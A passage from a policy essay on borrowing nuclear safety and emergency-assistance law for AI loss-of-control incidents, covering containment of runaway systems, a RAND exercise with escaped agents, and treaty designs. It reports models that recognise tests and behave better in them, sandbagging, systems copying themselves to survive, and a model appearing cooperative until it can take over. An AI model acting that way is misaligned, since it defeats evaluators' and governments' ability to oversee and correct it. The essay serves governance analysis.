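5. Teams travel to the site, or experts work from their own laboratories and offices.
6. The IAEA writes a final report within 60 days.

The network responds to emergencies whatever their cause, so a government can ask for help before it knows whether the cause was a fault or sabotage.

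In an exercise that PreventionWeb describes, 22 countries and three international organisations responded with offers of help and detailed plans, at a time when the network had 34 member states. The network has never had a comparable test at a damaged power plant. Japan did not request help under the Convention after Fukushima, and the IAEA added a category for on-site advice at nuclear installations only after that accident.

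The Convention has been more useful in smaller accidents, especially in countries with few specialists. On 2 December 2001, three men from the village of Lia in western Georgia were gathering firewood when they found two metal objects so hot that the snow around them had melted. The men kept warm beside the objects overnight. The objects contained strontium-90 and came from abandoned Soviet generators, which had turned the heat of radioactive decay into electricity. The men soon began vomiting, and two developed severe burns.

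Georgia asked the IAEA for help in early January 2002. The agency sent experts to advise on treating the men and recovering the sources. In early February, Georgian workers moved the sources into a lead-lined container, each spending no more than about 40 seconds near them. The two worst-injured men needed treatment that Georgian hospitals could not provide, so one went to France and the other to Russia. One of them died in 2004.

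Georgia kept control throughout, and its own people did the most dangerous work. Foreign help was mainly knowledge, equipment and hospital care. But Georgia did not ask for help until a month after the exposure, and no international network can shorten that delay if the government does not yet know what has happened or has not asked for help.

### Helping a rival before anything goes wrong

Before an accident, the Convention also lets states ask the IAEA for help with emergency plans, laws, training and radiation monitoring. Other governments, sometimes rivals, have often helped directly with the safety of the technology itself.

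Ding studied American help to the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and found that sharing more complex technology took more trust and closer cooperation. According to Hatz's summary, this is because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops people from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The basic idea is simple enough to explain in a speech, and in December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, discussed such safeguards in public, partly for a Soviet audience. Building a good lock into a particular warhead is harder, because the engineer has to know how the warhead works.

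After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian weapons laboratories spent years improving the protection of Russian nuclear material. Their scientists got to know one another during visits to each other's sites. A smaller exchange between American and Chinese laboratories began in the 1990s but ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American weapons secrets.

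Three relationships are a small sample, and trust may result from cooperation as well as being a condition for it. The Russian and American scientists presumably trusted one another more after ten years than at the start. Still, the distinction between simple and complex help is useful for AI. A company can publish a rule for pausing a model after an alert without revealing much. Helping a rival find hidden goals inside the rival's most advanced model might require access to that model. This help could also make the model more useful, just as a better lock may make a government more comfortable deploying a weapon.

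### What help in an AI emergency would involve

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response to a runaway AI system into containment, neutralisation and recovery. Containment cuts the system off from what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and electricity. Neutralisation removes the threat before anyone reconnects these resources. Otherwise, dormant copies on other devices could restart the emergency.

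Other countries could help with four tasks, three of which have a rough counterpart in RANET.

| Task | What helpers would do | Nearest nuclear service |
|---|---|---|
| Find copies | Search for the model's files and for unexplained computing activity | Finding lost radioactive sources |
| Cut off computing power and network access | Suspend accounts, isolate machines, switch off data centres | None |
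| Restore damaged systems | Rebuild them from clean backups | Decontamination |
| Lend experts | Analyse the model's behaviour and advise on the response | Assessment and advice |

Finding a dormant copy of a model is harder than finding lost radioactive material, because the copy gives off no radiation for a detector to pick up. A developer could circulate a digital fingerprint of the model's file, a short code calculated from its contents, and data centres could search for matches. This search would find only exact copies, because changing a single number in the model changes the fingerprint. A large model is easier to notice when it is running, because it needs many processors.

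The best way to cut off an AI system depends on what has gone wrong. For accidents in which no system resists the response, such as many AI agents interacting faster than people can follow, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers similar to the system that shuts down a reactor in an emergency. Governments could install them now with fairly little political difficulty. For a system that works against its operators, he recommends measures that escalate from closer monitoring to shutting down networks and finally power supplies. Even the milder network shutdowns would disrupt hospitals and food deliveries, so he also wants governments to prepare for the damage their own response would do.

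*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three drastic, last-resort measures that the United States might be able to take alone. It could detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, try to shut down the internet, or release specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue system. Vermeer's figures imply that covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take 50 to 100 detonations, and buildings would shield much of the equipment inside. Other countries could also mistake the detonations for a nuclear attack. An internet shutdown would not be fully effective because data can take too many alternative routes. The hunting programs are speculative and might themselves escape control. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably and that governments need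 to coordinate before a crisis.

Preparation for AI emergencies has barely begun. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends a shared definition, agreed criteria for detection, and regular exercises by developers. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 does name AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

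### An exercise with a runaway system

In 2025 the research organisation RAND tested how American officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which players advised the US president. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

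The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan if China had attacked, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if an AI system had escaped. Preparing for war would make that cooperation very difficult, so a wrong guess in the first week could be harmful. All four groups wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before a crisis.

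Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. An assistance agreement could start with measures like these, because governments could help one another with them while investigators were still looking for the culprit. RANET is a good precedent for this because it provides assistance whatever the cause of an emergency.

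Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were researchers. Their wishes are reasonable evidence of what officials and researchers like them think the government lacks. The exercise provides little evidence about how well an early response would work, because its designers decided in advance that the agents would spread.

### Who could act now

Developers, cloud companies and national cyber response teams could all do something today. Their powers vary by country, but the main gaps are similar.

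| Who | What they can do | What authority they usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Stop the model on its own computers; supply logs and fingerprints | The right to enter or switch off other people's computers |
| Cloud provider | Suspend a customer and isolate machines | Authority over other providers; often, a free hand to inspect customers' data |
| National cyber response team | Warn, advise and coordinate | The power to order private companies to disconnect; any power abroad |

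In the United States, for example, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, can issue binding emergency directives to civilian federal agencies, but not to private companies. Players in the RAND exercise thought the government could do little to shut down infected vehicles, robots and industrial equipment without the cooperation of the companies that make and run them, some of which are foreign. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* suggests that developers and cloud providers set up formal routes for escalating such problems.

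Courts can authorize a government to use technical help from another country. In 2024, French authorities and the security company Sekoia offered other governments a way to make PlugX, a spying program, delete itself from infected computers. Each government decided whether to use it on its own territory. The FBI obtained court warrants and removed PlugX from more than 4,000 American computers.

This resembled the international assistance described in the nuclear convention, with foreign expertise and local control. But the operation took months even though PlugX had a built-in command for deleting itself. A system that resisted removal would be much harder to deal with, and copies could spread while a judge considered the application.

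### An emergency in several countries at once

A damaged reactor stays where it is, even if its fallout crosses borders. AI models already run in more than one data centre, as Vox notes, and a system trying to survive might copy itself to any server it could reach.

The Assistance Convention lets a country ask for help with an accident that began elsewhere. If a similar treaty had covered AI, Australia could have asked the United States for help when OpenAI's agent entered the Australian Medicare portal in June 2026. Australia probably needed the agent's logs most, and an American company held them. Even if the US government had agreed to help, it would have needed a legal way to obtain them.

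The nuclear model, in which one country asks for help and others provide it, fits less well once copies of an AI system are running in many countries. Every country that hosts a copy then has to act, preferably at the same time. If ten countries host copies and each independently has a 90% chance of removing all those on its territory, the probability that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and one surviving copy could spread again. Helping the weakest country would therefore protect all the others, which gives governments a stronger reason to help than they have in most nuclear accidents.

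A government that refuses to act is a harder problem. The nuclear convention lets it decline both to ask for help and to give it. Gruetzemacher accepts that containing an AI system that has spread worldwide will require either coordination or violations of other countries' sovereignty. A treaty that depends on consent can make coordination more likely, but it cannot authorise one country to violate another's sovereignty.

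RANET's procedure would also be too slow if governments had to negotiate every action plan after the emergency began. Governments could agree in advance on who may order a disconnection, how quickly a cloud provider must respond and who pays. The nuclear rules on claims would need to cover damage in other countries. They make the requesting state responsible for damage that helpers cause on its territory, but switching off a data centre in Ireland could interrupt services in a dozen other countries.

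### What the helpers might learn

Under the Assistance Convention, both sides must protect any confidential information they receive and use it only for the agreed assistance. The IAEA limits who sees a request, and it shares the final report with other network members only if the countries involved consent. These rules are probably adequate for treating burns or recovering an old Soviet generator. Russia could take a patient from Georgia in 2002, despite poor relations between the two governments, because neither side was giving away anything of military value.

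An AI emergency could expose much more than a nuclear one. The developer risks losing the secrets that make it wary of outside reviewers, and its logs might also reveal unknown weaknesses in widely used software. The helper risks exposing its tools for finding a hidden system, which may be the ones its intelligence agencies use. A promise of confidentiality offers limited protection when the other party is a rival.

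Governments could reduce the problem by starting with the help that reveals least. A file's fingerprint reveals almost nothing about how the model works, and a list of suspicious network addresses reveals little more. Experts can also advise from their own countries, as some do through RANET, without connecting to the damaged systems. Allies could go further and exchange logs or send engineers. Ding's evidence suggests that the United States and China would find such help much harder to arrange, especially if they first tried during an emergency.

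## Where loss of control differs from a reactor accident

The main argument for borrowing from nuclear safety law is that hardly anyone wants an AI system to escape control, just as nobody wants a meltdown. But the two dangers differ in ways that affect which rules would work.

| | Diversion | Reactor accident | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a person intend it? | Yes, members of a government do | No | Usually not |
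| Whom does it harm first? | Nobody at first; later, the countries that the weapon threatens | Plant workers and people nearby | Whoever depends on the computers the system reaches, in any country |
| Does the hazard adapt to protective measures? | Yes, because officials study how inspectors work | No | Possibly, if the system can recognise a test or find gaps in its controls |
| Can outsiders measure it? | Partly, as missing material or traces of it | Yes, as radiation | Barely, because most of the evidence is in the developer's logs |
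| Where is it? | At a declared plant or a hidden site | At a known, fixed site | On any suitable computers, perhaps in several countries at once |
| What does the state gain by taking the risk? | A weapon | Electricity, sooner or more cheaply | A lead over its rivals |

The last column is partly conjecture, because nobody has yet seen a severe loss of control. A runaway system is hard to measure and locate, which mainly hampers warning and rescue. Adaptation and the gain from taking the risk cause problems earlier, when a government has to decide whether a system is safe enough and, if not, whether to wait until it is.

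### Testing a system that may recognise the test

A pump that fails once in 1,000 starts fails about as often when an inspector is present. Staff may prepare for an inspection, but the physics of the pump, pipes and fuel stays the same, so engineers can use tests to predict how equipment will perform in service.

This inference is weaker for AI models. The International AI Safety Report 2026 noted that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. During 2025 and 2026, developers and outside evaluators found leading models writing in their reasoning that a scenario looked like a test. In some experiments, models misbehaved less often when they wrote this. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, some models behaved worse.

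None of this proves that a model has hidden aims. Test scenarios often contain giveaways, such as an invented company or incriminating emails that are too easy to find, and a model trained on much of the internet has probably processed descriptions of such tests. It may behave well because its training rewarded caution in such situations. A test can also overstate the danger, because a model that treats the scenario as fiction may play along with a crime it would not commit in real use. And suppressing part of a model's internal activity may disturb more than its recognition of tests.

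But a machine can mislead a regulator without having aims of its own. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the exhaust controls fully only during those tests. Researchers measured the exhaust of moving cars and found that they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. People at Volkswagen did this deliberately, but an AI model might learn similar behavior in training without anyone intending it, and its test results would be just as misleading.

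An invented example shows how much a regulator could lose. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models would cause serious harm in use, and that a test catches 90 of them and passes all the safe models. Of the 910 models that pass, 10 are dangerous, or about 1 in 91. If the test were run three times with independent results, that share would fall to about 1 in 9,000.

Now suppose that half of the dangerous models always recognise this kind of test and behave well in it. The test catches 45 of the other 50, so 55 of the 955 models that pass are dangerous, or 5.8%. Repeating the test hardly helps, because the same 50 pass every time and still make up about 5.3% of the models that pass. Recognition acts as a common-cause failure, like the flood that disables several barriers at a reactor.

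Tests of what a model can do have a similar weakness. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that answers biology questions well, for example, may not be able to help a novice build a weapon. But a failed test is weak evidence of safety if the model performs below its ability during tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

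*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes the worst case, in which a system appears cooperative until it has the chance to take over. The paper treats this as one possibility among several and acknowledges great uncertainty about its likelihood. Tests would be unreliable even without this scenario if a system simply behaved better in them than in use.

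Safeguards are a more useful precedent here than nuclear safety, because IAEA inspectors expect concealment. They make some visits unannounced and compare records with evidence the operator does not control. An auditor of AI models could examine a model's internal activity, retrain it to see whether hidden abilities emerge, and monitor it in real use, as the researchers did with Volkswagen's cars. For the most dangerous systems, however, monitoring in real use might provide no clear evidence until an accident happens.

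### When the safety work costs a government its lead

A government that fears an accident has a reason to pay for safety, but it also considers the cost. Suppose some safety work on an AI system costs 0.5 units and reduces the probability of an accident by one percentage point. An accident would cost the state responsible 100 units and everyone else 900.

The state's own expected saving is 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is more than 0.5, so the state does the work unprompted. An incentive convention suits this situation well because other governments only need to point out the danger and share good methods.

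But suppose the work also delays the system, and the delay loses the state an advantage worth 3. The state would then give up 3.5 to save 1, so it skips the work, even though the work would have saved the world as a whole 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.

In general, a state that considers only its own interests does the work if

r × L > c + a

where r is the reduction in the probability of an accident, L is the state's own loss if one happens, c is the cost of the work and a is the advantage it forfeits. Peer review can persuade a government that r or L is larger than it thought, or lower c by spreading cheaper methods. In this example, lowering c would not be enough, because even free safety work would mean giving up 3 to save 1.

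L depends on where the hazard is. A reactor is in the state that licensed it, so that state usually suffers a large share of the damage. If 400 of the total loss of 1,000 fell on the state in the example, the work would save it 4, and it would do the work despite the delay. An AI system's first victims may be abroad, as they were when an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal in 2026.

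The advantage also depends on what rivals do. Suppose states A and B face the same choice, and 100 of the 900 in damage abroad would fall on the other state. If only one does the work, it loses an advantage worth 3 and its rival gains 3. If both do it, neither gains a lead. The table shows each state's gain or loss compared with both skipping the work.

| | B does the work | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
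| A does the work | A +1.5, B +1.5 | A −2.5, B +4 |
| A skips it | A +4, B −2.5 | A 0, B 0 |

A is better off skipping the work whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore skip it, although if both did it, each would gain 1.5 and the rest of the world would save 16. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises does not solve it, because each state gains by breaking its promise if the other keeps its own.

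Verification can help. If each state could quickly see that the other had stopped the work, and would then stop too, neither could expect to keep the gain of 4 for long. The realistic choice would be between 1.5 for both and nothing for both. So competing governments may need inspectors even for a danger that none of them wants.

The result depends heavily on the size of the risk. If the same work reduced the probability of an accident by five percentage points, each state would cut its own expected losses by 5 and would do the work whatever its rival did. The same would be true if each state expected far greater damage at home. A government convinced that loss of control would kill most of its own people has little reason to race, except perhaps a fear that a less careful rival will cause the disaster anyway. Much of the disagreement about which treaty AI needs is therefore about how large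 the danger is and how large governments believe it to be.

### The reckless state

A government that skips the work in this example is reckless. To stay ahead, it accepts a risk that falls mostly on other people. It does not want an accident, and it does not have to lie to anyone.

Nuclear history has cases of recklessness too. In 1983, tests at the Ignalina plant in Soviet Lithuania showed that in reactors of the Chernobyl type, inserting the control rods could briefly raise the power instead of reducing it. The designers knew of the problem, but the operators at Chernobyl did not understand how dangerous it was, and nobody had corrected it there by April 1986, when it contributed to the explosion.

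Neither body of nuclear law deals well with a reckless government. Safeguards inspectors look for false declarations, but a reckless government's declarations may all be true. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, it could submit an honest report, hear the criticism and continue as before.

A treaty that bans risky training runs would also give a government a motive to hide runs it could otherwise conduct openly. Cass-Beggs and colleagues expect states to have strong incentives to seek an advantage by breaking or ignoring joint commitments. Some reckless states could therefore cheat, and the treaty would need a way to catch them.

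Another approach is to make recklessness more expensive. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) point to the Outer Space Treaty, which makes states responsible for their companies' activities. They suggest that governments might supervise AI developers more carefully if they had to answer for a catastrophic system. In the example, the state would do the work if it expected to pay more than 250 of the 900 in damage abroad. But it might reasonably doubt that it would have to pay. The Soviet Union paid no compensation to other countries after Chernobyl, and the worst kind of AI disaster might leave nobody to claim it.

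Other governments can use trade restrictions to penalise a state before an accident happens. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Trager and others for an international organisation that would certify whether states enforce AI safety standards. To keep their certificates, states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Scholefield and colleagues also cite research by Hoffman and others (2022), which found that treaties have worked better when they deal with trade or finance and include enforcement. Exclusion from trade could deter a country that needs foreign customers, but it would be a weaker threat against the United States or China, which have huge domestic markets.

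### Objections to any nuclear model

Some writers think AI policy should drop the nuclear comparison altogether. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by the London think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) consider IAEA safeguards extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. They attribute this success partly to physics. A bomb requires special materials, and inspectors can detect even tiny traces of them. AI is mostly software, which is hard to contain once a developer has released it openly.

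AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's strategic position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. The article describes non-proliferation as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. It argues that chips probably don't qualify, because smugglers have brought large numbers of advanced ones into China and better algorithms can partly replace them. It acknowledges that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, but calls this unproven.

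Klyman and Piliero, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, are less dismissive of chips, which they compare with the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. They write that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's necessary computing power in 2024. But they see no line between peaceful and harmful AI like the one between reactor fuel and bomb material, because a system that helps design a medicine could also help design a poison. The AI industry is also mostly private. In 2023, companies built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two.

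These are serious objections to a system that tries to keep AI from certain countries, but they are weaker against rules on accidents, which do not require anyone to withhold the technology.

The critics' preferences support this distinction, because they reject the IAEA's inspectors as a model but accept much of what nuclear safety regulators do. AI Frontiers recommends learning from the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets safety standards for flying, and from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Afina and Lewis also favour an approach like the FDA's, with staged releases, audits and risk assessments. The FDA can refuse to let a company sell a new drug, so a full equivalent for AI would be stricter than the laws in the EU, California and New York.

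They could reply that AI's generality also causes problems for safety rules. The world has a few hundred power reactors, and each has a licence holder whom the regulator can identify. Once a developer publishes a model, thousands of people can run and modify it without a licence. AI also delivers its value gradually, so each new model offers a further advantage and with it a further reason to skip safety work. This reply is largely right about published models. It applies less to the most advanced systems as long as a few companies keep them on their own or rented computers.

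Afina and Lewis also question whether AI poses a catastrophic risk. In June 2023 they saw no hard scientific evidence that it did, and they worried that the idea was distracting people from harms already affecting ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 showed that systems can act in ways their developers neither intended nor noticed in time, but those incidents fell far short of threatening humanity. Afina and Lewis wanted governments to consider the larger risks step by step as evidence accumulated. Incident-reporting rules fit that advice because they are fairly cheap and produce such evidence.

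Afina and Lewis suggest the International Telecommunication Union as a model for faster-moving technical rules. Its radio regulations have the force of a treaty, and governments revise them at conferences. But these conferences take place only every three to four years, no more often than the nuclear review meetings.

Klyman and Piliero would restrict what states do with AI instead of who has it. Their precedents include the 2015 American–Chinese pledge not to steal intellectual property through hacking and the American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. They would adapt the second so that governments announce dangerous AI incidents and the start of large training runs. Pledges like these work for conduct that a government chooses, such as ordering a cyberattack, but no government can promise that an AI system in its country will never carry one out. It can promise to make its companies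 take precautions, and Klyman and Piliero also call for compulsory risk assessments before companies deploy advanced systems.

### Audits that lead to a pause

Supporters of a stronger treaty want someone other than the competing governments to judge the risk. Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes would judge the risk and have the power to pause development. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and they think it could work only if both the United States and China joined.

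The treaty would apply above a threshold of computation, which the institutes would choose and could revise. The paper cites proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 10,000. Some other proposals exempt a joint international laboratory from their limits, but this treaty would not, presumably because an accident there would be just as harmful.

If models recognise tests, the treaty's audits of models are its weakest part. But the treaty would not rely on those tests alone. Government auditors would have access to a model's internal workings, and accredited private auditors would examine the developer's security and management. The management audits would cover "safety culture", the nuclear industry's term for a shared commitment within an organisation to treat safety as the overriding priority. IAEA teams interview plant staff about it, and an auditor could similarly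 ask AI engineers whether they feel free to stop a training run. Their answers would not depend on how the model behaves in tests. Staff can mislead an auditor too, but auditors have long experience with that problem.

A reckless government is harder for the treaty to deal with. The institutes would decide whether a risk was unacceptable, but the states would have to enforce the pause. If an institute judged the risk from a leading American model unacceptable, the US government would have to stop an American company from building something that might put the country ahead.

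Supporters can answer that the audit would at least reveal the choice. A government that ignored the finding would clearly breach the treaty, and its rivals would know at once. In the two-state example, this knowledge makes restraint possible, because neither state can expect to gain an advantage unnoticed. Scholefield and colleagues add that international inspectors could reduce suspicion between governments. But the rivals might respond to a breach by dropping their own precautions, which would start the race that the audit was supposed to prevent.

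### A framework convention with protocols

A framework convention lets states agree on aims and procedures first and add detailed duties later, in separate protocols that each state can join. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest nine protocols, on subjects such as access to AI, sharing its economic benefits, military use and public safety. They suggest that states negotiate the public safety protocol early, because the harm could be enormous and might come within a few years. This protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers.

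| Tier | Risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negligible | No common restrictions |
| 2 | Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets common standards |
| 3 | Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system |
| 4 | Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until adequate safety measures exist |

Five bodies would run the arrangement. A council of governments would make the political decisions, a commission would assess the science, and an agency would set standards and monitor compliance. The other two would be the joint laboratory and an adjudicator for disputes.

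Under the plan, governments would decide how much risk to accept, perhaps with reference to industries such as nuclear power, and scientists would estimate how much risk a particular system poses. When the scientists disagreed, regulators would use the most cautious of the reasonable estimates, which would give developers a reason to improve the methods for estimating risk. This caution would help if models recognised when they were being tested, although regulators might still place a model in too low a tier if it concealed its abilities well enough.

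The third tier addresses recklessness directly. If rival states build the most powerful permitted systems together, none of them loses a lead over the others by delaying, so the variable *a* in the formula falls to zero. But the United States and China would have to hand over their most valuable AI projects to a shared institution. The Soviet Union rejected a similar demand in the Baruch Plan. Cass-Beggs and colleagues admit that their plan requires perhaps unprecedented cooperation, and that geopolitical tension could make AI developers more secretive and more tolerant of risk.

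Framework conventions also have a reputation for being slow and vague. States adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, but its first protocol with binding limits on emissions, the Kyoto Protocol, took effect only in 2005. Negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI convention took about two years, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) by the Berlin think tank GPPi. The convention contains no specific rules on loss of control.

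*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) answers this objection well by recommending a hybrid convention, with a wide scope but also specific obligations from the start on issues where states already agree. Scholefield and colleagues note that this convention would also list the planned protocols and set timetables for negotiating them.

The ozone treaties show that a framework can lead to binding rules fairly quickly. The 1985 framework convention led to the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, which limited the production of ozone-depleting chemicals and restricted trade in them with countries that stayed out. Two and a half years is fast for a treaty, but an AI developer may release several generations of models in that time. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would therefore let a core group of states adopt the safety protocol first, with the aim of making it universal later.

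### Inspections and safety conventions together

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) draws on both bodies of nuclear law. The Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing that grew out of an annual conference in China. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, and contributors came from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent and from universities in several countries.

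The report lists the Non-Proliferation Treaty under the heading "nuclear safety", alongside the conventions on safety, early notification and assistance. It presents them as a single system, "both coercive and cooperative", from which AI governance could learn. Its models for a United Nations platform include the peer review of the Convention on Nuclear Safety and the emergency procedures of the World Health Organization. It suggests the INES severity scale for agreeing on categories of AI risk.

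This is misleading as a description of nuclear law. States deliberately kept inspectors out of the safety conventions, so coercion and cooperation belong to separate treaties that address different problems. INES rates events that have already happened, whereas the report calls for categories of future risks. Anyone who took the report literally might think the IAEA has powers over unsafe reactors that no government has given it.

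Combining safety conventions with safeguards may still suit AI better than either would alone, because competing states need both to cooperate against the danger and to check on one another. The report argues that AI's autonomy and its spread across so many fields call for new arrangements built on existing institutions, not simple copies of them. It is also evidence that an organisation close to the Chinese government was willing to publish proposals on loss of control in 2025, a year after Chinese negotiators had treated the subject as an academic concern.

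The proposals are weakest on authority and speed. The report calls for mechanisms that could quickly suspend dangerous research or halt the deployment of a system, but it does not say who would give the order or what would happen if a powerful state refused. It proposes that the platform have a mandate from the UN General Assembly, to which nearly 200 governments belong, while noting that international rules take years to negotiate and AI systems change within months or even weeks. A supporter of this plan could reply that a narrower group would lack legitimacy, since only seven UN members had taken part in all seven main AI governance initiatives that the UN counted in 2024, and 118 had taken part in none. That is a good reason to let every country help write the rules, but a weaker reason to make an emergency response wait for all of them, especially when most of the leading developers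 are in two countries.
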